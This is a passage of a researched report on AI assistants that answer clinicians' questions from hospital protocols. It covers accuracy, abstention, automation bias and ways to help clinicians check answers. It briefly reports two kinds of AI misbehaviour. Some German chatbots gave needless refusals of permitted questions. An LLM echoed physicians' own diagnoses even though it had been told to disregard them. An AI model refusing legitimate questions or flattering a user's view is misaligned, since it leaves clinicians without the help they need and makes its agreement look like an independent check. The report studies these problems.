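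A simulation also removes some causes of error. The case description supplies the patient's facts, whereas a doctor on a ward may forget to mention an allergy. Doctors in a simulation are also not interrupted. Kelly mentions no cases that the guidelines failed to cover, and the Oxford chatbot did worst on such cases. Kelly acknowledges that the study is early evidence from one site. According to Eolas Medical's *Infectious diseases and antimicrobial stewardship*, trials in real care are under way.

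Eolas Medical's press release *Ask Eolas Eliminates Antibiotic Prescribing Errors in Nature Study* (2026) says the study had support from the NIHR Northwest London Patient Safety Research Collaboration, which is part of Britain's publicly funded health research system. Public funding is reassuring, but neither the release nor Kelly's post says whether the company paid for any of the work or has financial ties to any of the researchers. A hospital considering the tool should check the declarations in the journal article. The study assigned clinicians at random but involved no patients. The release calls it a "randomized controlled trial", while the article's title calls it "a user-testing and simulation evaluation".

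Instructing a language model to use only the supplied passages makes incorrect additions less likely, but they can still occur when the model writes its own sentences. Kelly argues that Ask Eolas does not generate answers from general medical knowledge, because it draws only on the hospital's guidelines. The Oxford team restricted its chatbot in the same way, and some of the chatbot's answers still contained incorrect additions.

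### Quoting the protocol instead of rewriting it

In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) at University College London avoided this problem by not letting the model write any of the answer. Their chatbot covers six of University College London Hospital's guidelines, including those on pancreatitis and low potassium. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, first picks the guideline that matches the question. It then receives that guideline with every line numbered, and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines. Ordinary code prints those lines word for word. The team added the section's name to the start of each line beforehand, so a line about treatment stays labelled as treatment.

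With this design, the chatbot cannot invent a dose, and across all the tests Ive and colleagues found no content from outside the guideline. But its answers include surplus text. In an automatic test on fixed questions, the chatbot returned every line in the doctors' reference answers, but on average only 43 percent of the lines it returned were in those answers. For the guideline on hot, swollen joints, the figure was 10 percent. In one published example, a doctor asks what dose of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to give into a vein. The reply lists blood pressure targets for three different periods before giving the starting rate of 1 to 3 milligrams an hour.

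The perfect score for finding relevant lines came from an automatic test that combined five runs of the model for each question, but the seven doctors who tried the tool saw the result of a single run. They reported one major omission in 39 answers to fixed questions. When they asked their own questions about simulated patients, they reported one major omission in 16 answers, and the share of answers they rated "very relevant" fell from 85 to 44 percent. A hospital would have to run the model five times for every question to get the result in the automatic test. Even then, a test on six short guidelines can't rule out omissions in a collection of hundreds.

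An assistant that searches hospital protocols can paraphrase or quote them, and the two methods fail in different ways. A paraphrase can combine the usual dose, the kidney adjustment and the allergy exception in two sentences, but it can also change a number or omit a condition. A quotation keeps the protocol's exact wording, but the doctor has to find her answer in it and combine the parts herself. If the assistant quotes the line with the dose but not the next line with the exception, the quotation misleads her just as a careless summary would. Neither method helps if the search opened an outdated protocol.

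An assistant could combine the two designs by summarising the steps of the sepsis protocol and quoting the lines with doses, thresholds and exceptions word for word, because a small change of wording does most harm there. This proposal is based on how summarising and quoting each fail, and no one appears to have compared it with either design alone.

### Giving the model every protocol at once

Singapore General Hospital's chatbot, Peach, has the text of 35 protocols for preparing patients for surgery in its instructions, so the model receives all of them with every question (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*). This avoids the errors that come from cutting protocols into passages, ranking them and fetching the wrong one.

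The full protocols ran to more than 400 pages, but the platform accepted at most 45,000 words, so the team summarised them in 35,634 words. At the same average length, summaries of about 44 protocols would have reached the limit. Newer models accept far more text, but whoever writes the summaries can still leave out an exception before the text reaches the model.

Five nurses and five junior doctors tested Peach on real patients. They made their own decisions before typing in their questions, so the answers could not affect anyone's care. They asked 80 questions, and 78 of the answers (97.5 percent) were accurate. The team then submitted each question twice more, and 96.7 percent of all 240 answers were accurate.

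Peach answered only one question wrongly all three times. A patient awaiting cataract surgery was taking empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and Peach advised stopping it one day before the operation instead of three. The protocol gave the three-day rule for "SGLT2 inhibitors (eg. dapagliflozin)". An anaesthetist would know that empagliflozin belongs to the same group, but the protocol did not name it. After the team added the drug's name and the words "all other drugs in the same family", Peach answered correctly all three times. The hospital could correct this error by editing the protocol, but the error also shows that text that is clear to human readers can be too vague for software.

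Ke and colleagues report 97.9 percent accuracy after the correction and describe this as significantly better than 95 percent. That comparison is weak because the increase comes entirely from asking the corrected question again, and the calculation treats 240 answers as independent when they came from only 80 questions. Ke and colleagues also count four hallucinations among the original answers but list eight. They use the word for any answer that could harm a patient, which is broader than the usual meaning. The fairest summary of the trial is 78 correct answers out of 80.

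### Whether the search is any faster

Hospitals buy these tools largely to save time, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the London test, doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions in the PDF guidelines and 34 seconds to get them from the chatbot. However, the 34 seconds cover typing and waiting for the reply, and apparently not reading through the surplus lines.

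An earlier tool, Medwise, slowed doctors down in real work. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* (Ejaz, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) studied this search engine for local guidelines at a 550-bed hospital in Bangor, north Wales. A researcher shadowed ten doctors who used the hospital intranet and their other usual sources, and later another ten who had Medwise on their phones. Searches with Medwise took 43 seconds longer on average according to the paper's abstract, though the averages in its results (41 and 88 seconds) differ by 47. They were also no more likely to resolve the question.

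The two groups were not matched, so the study can't show that Medwise caused the delay. The doctors who had it were more experienced, with a median of 54 months in practice compared with 23. They also received it near the end of a rotation, when they already knew where to find most things. They made 39 searches, compared with the other group's 67, and may have looked up only the harder questions. Medwise did not use an LLM at the time, so the result is a poor guide to current tools. Three of the seven authors worked for the company, which makes the unfavourable finding more credible, if anything.

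One difference did favour Medwise. Doctors in the intranet group turned to Google for 11 of 67 searches, while those with Medwise never did. Ejaz and colleagues suggest testing such a tool on staff who have just started a post and don't yet know where to find information.

Peach's time savings are smaller than the publicity suggests. The Straits Times reported that it cut documentation by nearly six minutes per patient and would save up to 660 hours of doctors' time a year. That claim rests on a randomised trial with 14 physicians and 272 patient encounters. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, notes that Peach did not significantly reduce documentation time overall, and that the financial benefit was a modelled estimate, not savings the hospital had made. The analysis also moved 26 cases into the comparison group because doctors had Peach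 but did not use it, which undoes part of the randomisation. According to *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, the time savings appeared for patients of moderate complexity and for more experienced physicians, although Peach's developers intended it especially for new junior doctors.

### Questions the protocols don't cover

A search that ranks passages always returns a top result, even when no document covers the question. If the sepsis protocol doesn't mention patients on dialysis, the closest passage will be about sepsis in general, and the language model may turn it into a confidently worded answer about dialysis. To decline to answer in such cases, the tool has to detect that a passage on the right subject doesn't contain the answer.

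The Oxford chatbot often failed to recognise questions that its guidelines didn't cover. Of the 66 questions that people wrote, nine were outside the guidelines. The chatbot identified five of these and advised the user to consult a specialist. Nine questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent. Even at 85 percent, the chatbot would still give some unsupported answers in daily use.

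The London chatbot may have a similar gap. In the published example of its instructions, the model must choose a topic from a fixed list and return only the topic's name, with no option for "none of these". The São Paulo developers gave their model conflicting instructions, telling it to consult papers and websites when the protocols lacked an answer, but never to recommend a drug the protocols did not cover.

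Peach often answers without a protocol. Of 54 answers that the evaluators classified, 27 were not in the guidelines. Most of Peach's answers were accurate, because the model can draw on general medical knowledge and the evaluators accepted international guidelines or expert agreement where the hospital had no rule. If Peach had abstained whenever it lacked a protocol, its users would have lost many good answers. But answering without one also led to some of its errors. It twice advised stopping methotrexate, an arthritis drug, before surgery, contrary to international consensus. It also recommended an electrocardiogram when the user had supplied too few facts to decide.

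Developers can make a tool abstain more often, for example by requiring a higher similarity score before it answers. This removes some wrong answers and some right ones. The table compares the Oxford results for the 200 simulated questions with invented results for a stricter setting.

| | Oxford result | Stricter setting (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 186 | 160 |
| Fully correct | 162 | 145 |
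| Partly correct | 14 | 11 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 4 |
| Not answered | 14 | 40 |

The stricter tool would score higher on the usual measure, with 91 percent of its answers fully correct instead of 87 percent. But doctors would get a fully correct answer to only 73 percent of their questions, down from 81 percent. The hospital would lose 17 correct answers to avoid 6 incorrect ones. A vendor can therefore raise its advertised accuracy just by making the tool answer fewer questions, so a hospital should always ask what share of questions the tool declined.

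Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the question. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one. Answering does more good than harm on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means when:

*p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong antibiotic dose does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the tool should answer only when it has at least a 95 percent chance of being right. If a doctor asks which form to use for a blood test, a wrong answer may waste about as much time as a right one saves, so the tool should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A single threshold for the whole tool will therefore be too low for doses or too high for forms. Estimating the chance that a particular answer is right is harder than setting the thresholds, because a similarity score measures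 only how closely a passage matches the question.

Abstaining too readily also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. A doctor who gets several needless refusals, like some of those from the German rheumatology chatbots, may go back to searching the web or using a general chatbot that has none of the hospital's protocols.

As with drug stock, the tool can give a partial answer. For the patient on dialysis, it could quote the sepsis protocol's requirements for all patients, state that the protocol has no section on dialysis, and give the number of the on-call kidney specialist. If the hospital allows it to add general medical knowledge, it should label that part separately so the doctor doesn't mistake it for the hospital's rule.

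## Why clinicians miss the assistant's errors

Suppose the app tells the night-shift doctor to give 3.375 grams of piperacillin-tazobactam, when the right dose for her patient, who has weak kidneys, is 2.25 grams. The error does no harm if she notices it before she signs the order. Hospitals count on clinicians to catch such errors, and so do vendors whose disclaimers leave the final judgment to the clinician. Researchers have measured how often clinicians notice wrong alerts, wrong diagnoses and mistakes in discharge papers, and the results are not reassuring.

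### Complacency and bias

Much of the theory comes from studies of pilots and control-room operators, and it distinguishes two kinds of over-reliance. Automation complacency is a lapse in monitoring, as when a doctor stops checking an app's answers after weeks of good ones. Automation bias is a lapse in deciding, in which a doctor lets the app's answer replace her own search or judgment. It can happen the first time she uses an app, for example if she has the right dose in mind but gives it up because the screen shows a different one.

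Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for that attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

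Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong automated answer, as when the doctor orders the 3.375 grams. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the system did not raise it. For example, the app might recommend piperacillin-tazobactam without mentioning penicillin allergy, so the doctor doesn't look for one. Incomplete answers, which are very common in tests of prescribing advice, are an obvious cause of omission errors.

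Opening the source does not always help. Some people in these experiments looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

### Why checking declines

A check costs time now and only occasionally finds anything. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the time lost if nobody catches it, and *c* the time the check takes. Counting only time, a check is worthwhile when:

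*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. If the app is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check saves three minutes on average, which is more than it takes. At 2 percent, it saves only 1.2 minutes and isn't worth making. So a doctor who checks less as an app improves may be acting sensibly, at least for questions such as which form to use. For an antibiotic dose, *L* includes harm to the patient and is far larger than an hour. A busy night also raises *c*, because checking the intranet keeps the doctor from another sick patient.

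The doctor doesn't know the app's error rate, *e*, so she has to guess it from her own experience. But an app that is wrong 2 percent of the time still has a 36 percent chance of answering 50 questions in a row correctly. She also can't count the errors she doesn't notice.

The table shows what this could do in a hospital whose staff receive 2,000 answers a day. The catch rates are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured them for a hospital lookup app.

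| | Older app | Improved app |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong answers a day | 100 | 40 |
| Share that clinicians catch (assumed) | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 36 |

The improved app makes 60 percent fewer errors, but only 10 percent fewer get past clinicians. Clinicians used to find 60 errors a day and now find 4, so the app looks fifteen times better to them, which encourages them to check even less. If the error rate had fallen only to 3 percent and clinicians still caught 10 percent of errors, 54 errors a day would get through, more than before the improvement.

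### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

A famous case from before AI assistants shows how a clinician can have doubts and still go ahead. In July 2013, Pablo Garcia, aged 16, was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He should have had one tablet of the antibiotic Septra but swallowed 38½.

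Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in *The Overdose* (2015). A young physician wanted to order 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet, but typed "160" into a field set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied that by the boy's weight, about 38.6 kilograms, which turned the order into 38½ tablets. Alerts warned of an overdose, but the physician and the pharmacist both dismissed them, as hospital staff learn to do when most alerts don't matter. The order then went back to the pharmacy with a licensed physician's signature, according to EyeWorld (2017).

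A robot packed the tablets. The technology blog Rough Type points out that a pharmacist or technician handling so many pills would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months, was the last person who could have stopped the dose. She thought it looked large and considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how she scanned the barcode on the first pill, which confirmed the number, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She gave him the pills. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but later recovered.

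Levitt had a signed order, a package from the pharmacy and a matching scan. All three depended on the order, though they looked like separate confirmations. The robot packed what the order specified, and the scanner compared the pills with the same order. Neither compared the order with a normal dose. A doctor can get the same false reassurance by checking an assistant's dose against the reference the assistant took it from, as can a nurse who checks the assistant's roster against an EHR that copies that roster.

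The hospital's investigation also found other causes. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy satellite pharmacy and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. We need experiments to learn how often such things happen, because a single extraordinary case can't show that.

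### Decisions after wrong advice

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the system had no alerts. In another three it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In the last three it missed the dangerous drug and falsely flagged a safe one. The students could consult a drug reference, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

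| Alerts | Cases in which students prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Cases in which students left out a safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Comparing the first and last rows isolates the effect of relying on the system. Students who knew they had no alerts missed the dangerous drug half the time. When they had alerts but none appeared for that drug, they missed it nearly four times in five. They apparently took the lack of a warning to mean the drug was safe, and checked less than they would have without alerts.

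Neither longer cases nor interruptions made a measurable difference. This does not fit well with the idea that over-reliance arises only when several tasks compete, which Lyell and colleagues describe as the prevailing view in automation research. However, the only interruption in each case was a single dose calculation, which is less demanding than the interruptions clinicians face on a night shift.

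The same figures support using imperfect tools. If all these errors count equally, the students made 0.57 per case without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. At those rates, a system would reduce errors overall if it was wrong in fewer than a third of cases, and most assistants are wrong far less often than that. Automation bias is a reason to worry about particular errors, but it doesn't mean clinicians would be safer without a tool.

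Practising clinicians also accept wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial based in Lahore, Pakistan, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry on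 MedPath describes these as errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18 points. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors.

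The preprint blames automation bias for the loss, which goes further than the design allows, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Some physicians would have misdiagnosed a case on their own and got it right only with good advice. When they received bad advice instead, they lost some help, but the advice didn't mislead them. The students' results show how much this can matter. Wrong alerts raised the rate of missed drugs by 70 points compared with correct alerts, but 41 of those points were simply the difference between correct alerts and none. The Lahore trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to be more careful on 72 physicians.)

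### Errors that look right

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where an LLM drafted the discharge papers for 58 of the children and doctors edited the drafts before signing. The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support from the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

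A doctor who has just seen a child knows what happened, so she will probably notice an invented detail. She may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because she may read what she expects to find where the right words should be. She has a better chance of catching the error if the wrong words make no sense in context. The assistant in the Kenyan clinics once expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and a clinician would probably notice that.

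The missed errors in the discharge trial seem to have been mild, since reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records meant for physicians. But the doctors missed these errors even though they had edited 48 of the 58 drafts. A manager who saw only that figure would conclude that they were reviewing the drafts carefully.

The trial also suggests that catch rates could fall even if doctors don't become complacent. The doctors caught 24 of these 44 errors, or 55 percent. If a new version of the model stopped adding unsupported statements but expanded abbreviations just as badly, the same doctors working with the same care would catch 27 percent of the remaining errors. Better models may well remove the obvious errors before the subtle ones, leaving those that are harder to spot.

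Good writing also makes the assistant's errors harder to notice. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-structured summaries of invented research persuaded acute care physicians to act on the findings. Bad spelling or a gap in a handwritten note may warn the reader that the writer was rushed or unsure. An LLM's answers lack these signs, so doctors can't use the quality of the prose to decide which ones to check.

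People can be very good at finding errors when they know what a text ought to contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A doctor who dictated a note can check it against her memory of what she said. The night-shift doctor has less to compare the answer with when she asks for a dose, because she doesn't remember it or wants to be sure. *For the record* adds that omissions are particularly hard to find, even in notes.

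### Learning from experience

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians discover that an AI tool is unreliable by seeing how their patients fare. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The screen showed that an AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

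The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the experiment with 105 of the physicians, 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving average ratings of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the right answer was 50 for both.

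For the other 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest.

The physicians missed much of the evidence because of their own choices. In the experiment with the effective drug, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about recovery without the drug. A doctor who follows an assistant's advice is in a similar position. If it wrongly tells her that her first-choice drug is not in stock, for example, she never sees how the patient would have done on that drug.

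These experiments used labels rather than answers from an LLM, and doctors in practice know far more about their patients than a single word. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have assumed the classification had already been properly tested, as doctors usually can. Every physician saw labels attributed to an AI, so the results don't show whether labels from a laboratory or a senior colleague would have misled them less.

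### Advice followed and ignored in Kenya

Clinicians who ignore good advice also put patients at risk. The best evidence from real care comes from the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, where clinicians followed harmful advice and ignored helpful advice from the same tool, AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 responses that the tool, using GPT-4o, gave between July and September 2024. The reviewers compared the clinicians' notes from before and after each response.

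They judged 115 responses (7.8 percent) to contain potentially harmful advice, of which 37 raised major concerns. Clinicians followed this advice fully in 25 encounters and partly in 42, for a total of 67, or 58 percent. Follow-up reviews found no patients who were harmed as a result.

The clinicians' own notes were riskier than AI Consult's advice. In 547 encounters, the reviewers found a safety concern in what the clinician had written before asking for advice, most often an unsuitable medicine. After the tool responded, the clinician removed the risk fully in 67 of these encounters and partly in another 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as "fully mitigated", but its results do not.) In 362 encounters, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

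Clinicians changed nothing in 62 percent of all encounters. That figure overstates the missed opportunities, because more than half of the original notes contained no risk to correct. The 362 encounters are a better measure, and they outnumber the encounters in which clinicians adopted harmful advice by more than five to one.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice (58 percent versus 22 percent). Both percentages may reflect a habit of sticking to the first plan. When the team audited the responses that reviewers had flagged as major concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by leaving her plan unchanged, while helpful advice usually required her to change it. The percentages are also uncertain because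 a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns and the study had no comparison group of visits without the tool.

If that explanation is right, telling clinicians to trust the assistant less would do little to prevent the harmful cases, because in most of them the clinician made the mistake and the assistant failed to correct it. It could also lead more clinicians to ignore good advice.

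Other research confirms that doctors often make poor use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to an LLM diagnosed test cases no better than physicians without it, although the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Models have improved greatly since, so clinicians now lose more by ignoring them. Medical Economics reports that in roughly three-quarters of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. The tendency was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

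Doctors trust machines too much in some studies and too little in others. The difference probably depends partly on whether the doctor already has an opinion. A cardiologist who has made a diagnosis may dismiss an app that disagrees with her, then accept the name it gives for tonight's on-call surgeon without checking it. Exhausted doctors may stop checking an assistant's answers, or they may stop asking it anything. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on.

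### Roster and stock lookups over months

No study described here followed clinicians who used an app for months to look up who was on call or what the pharmacy had in stock. The experiments lasted a single session, and errors were very common in them. Half of the cases with alerts in the Australian experiment had wrong ones, and half of the cases in the flawed group in Lahore contained planted errors. No participant saw hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one. The experiments therefore measured automation bias but revealed little about complacency, so the steep fall in checking in the 2,000-answer example is still a hypothesis. The Kenyan review covered three months of real work, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it may not capture long-term trends.

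Clinicians may rely on the assistant even more for lookups than for advice about diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw an LLM's explanation first. A doctor who asks the assistant who covers cardiology almost never has an answer of her own before she sees the assistant's.

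On the other hand, users usually discover a wrong name within minutes, when the wrong doctor picks up the phone and says so. These quick corrections might keep users more alert to roster errors than to prescribing errors, which can take days to show. A false "yes" about drug stock also comes to light quickly, but a doctor could use the app for months without discovering a false "no".

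## What helps clinicians check an answer

Evidence that clinicians miss errors led Ashoo (2026) to ask, in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, whether physicians can still check what an AI tells them. Careful reading is not enough. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, in which physicians missed on average two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. A useful remedy has to show clinicians which answers to doubt, or make checking quick enough that they do it anyway.

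### A traffic light beside the answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases with ready-made advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians trained in using LLMs. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases.

One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw a nudge, a small change to the screen meant to steer behaviour without forcing it. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. A number and a coloured light beside each recommendation showed three LLMs' confidence in it.

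According to the trial's registry entry, Qazi and colleagues planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate the advice, and then average the ratings. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90 percent (an invented figure), ratings of 95, 90 and 80 would average about 88, and the light would be red.

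Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be trivial or large. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the nudge made a difference only in the three cases with planted errors, it raised scores in those cases by about 15 points.

The same physicians saw both the accuracy reminder and the light, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Looking at the light takes about a second, and nearly all the added time comes from the checks it prompts.

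### Where a confidence signal would come from

Planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than real ones. When a researcher replaces a good answer with a bad one, another capable model may well still produce the good one. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate the wrong answer highly. The trial had no group that saw deliberately misleading lights, so it doesn't show how much harm a green light on a wrong answer would do.

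A method that uses fewer resources is to ask one model the same question several times and check whether its answers are consistent. This would expose some unstable answers, such as GPT-4o's contradictory warnings about drug interactions. It would not have caught Peach's advice to stop empagliflozin one day before surgery, because Peach gave that wrong answer all three times.

Neither method works for the call roster. Three LLMs can't judge whether Dr Lim covers cardiology tonight if none of them can see the roster. For such questions, the signal has to come from the lookup. The app could show green if exactly one roster entry matched the service, site, role and time, and orange if two matched or somebody had changed the entry within the past hour. For drug stock, it could base the signal on the age of the count and the pharmacy's list of shortages. These rules come from reasoning about how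 lookups fail, and a hospital would have to test them.

Even a good signal produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a red light appears on 70 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones (both figures are invented). If half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, seven in eight red lights mark a real error, but if only 2 percent are wrong, one in eight does. A doctor who sees seven false red lights for every real one may start ignoring them, so the trial probably overstates how well the same signal would work on a ward.

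### Forming a view before asking

A doctor who forms her own opinion before seeing the assistant's answer can compare the two. This should make her less likely to adopt a wrong answer, but the evidence that it does is weak.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then revised or kept them. The AI also summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

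| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly. Physicians who worked through the case first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap widened to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions.

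These results do not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The AI averaged 87 percent, so its advice was usually worth following, and the trial had no planted errors to test how often physicians caught bad advice. When physicians worked first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that bears more directly on catching errors. In it, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

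This remedy also requires the doctor to have a view, and she rarely has one about the call roster. Even on clinical questions, she may know too little to form a useful opinion, because clinicians often ask about fields outside their own.

### When the errors add up

If a physician gives the AI her diagnoses before it answers, its answer can be less useful as an independent check. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half in which the AI had received the physician's answers and half in which it answered first. The AI's list included all three of her diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had received her answers, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. It had been instructed to disregard her answers. The physician could mistake this overlap for independent agreement when the AI had partly copied her.

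More broadly, W. Michael Brode argues in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out, according to Seugling's summary, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026). An invented example shows how this could happen. A doctor's first guess is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an assistant working independently is wrong in 10. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2 cases. In the other 26 cases with an error, they disagree, which gives the doctor a reason to check. Suppose instead that she includes her guess in the question and the assistant repeats half of her wrong guesses. Both are then wrong in about 11 cases, and they agree in most of them.

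According to Bihorac, Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI, and asks developers to build a chance to do this into their software. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that the doctor should also write down her view but leave it out of her first question. If she suspects pneumonia, for example, she can ask "What could explain these findings?" and mention pneumonia only after the assistant has answered.

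*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes similar habits, such as starting with a neutral question and asking the model to challenge the question's assumptions. It presents them as hypotheses for researchers to test. Leaving a guess out of the question takes no extra time, so it is worth doing even on such limited evidence. But the doctor must still include the facts, because leaving out a pregnancy or a penicillin allergy to keep the question neutral may make the answer dangerous.

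### Source links and explanations

A link lets the clinician compare the answer with the text behind it, provided the source is real. Early chatbots often invented references, a problem OpenEvidence appears to have largely solved. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three with attribution errors.

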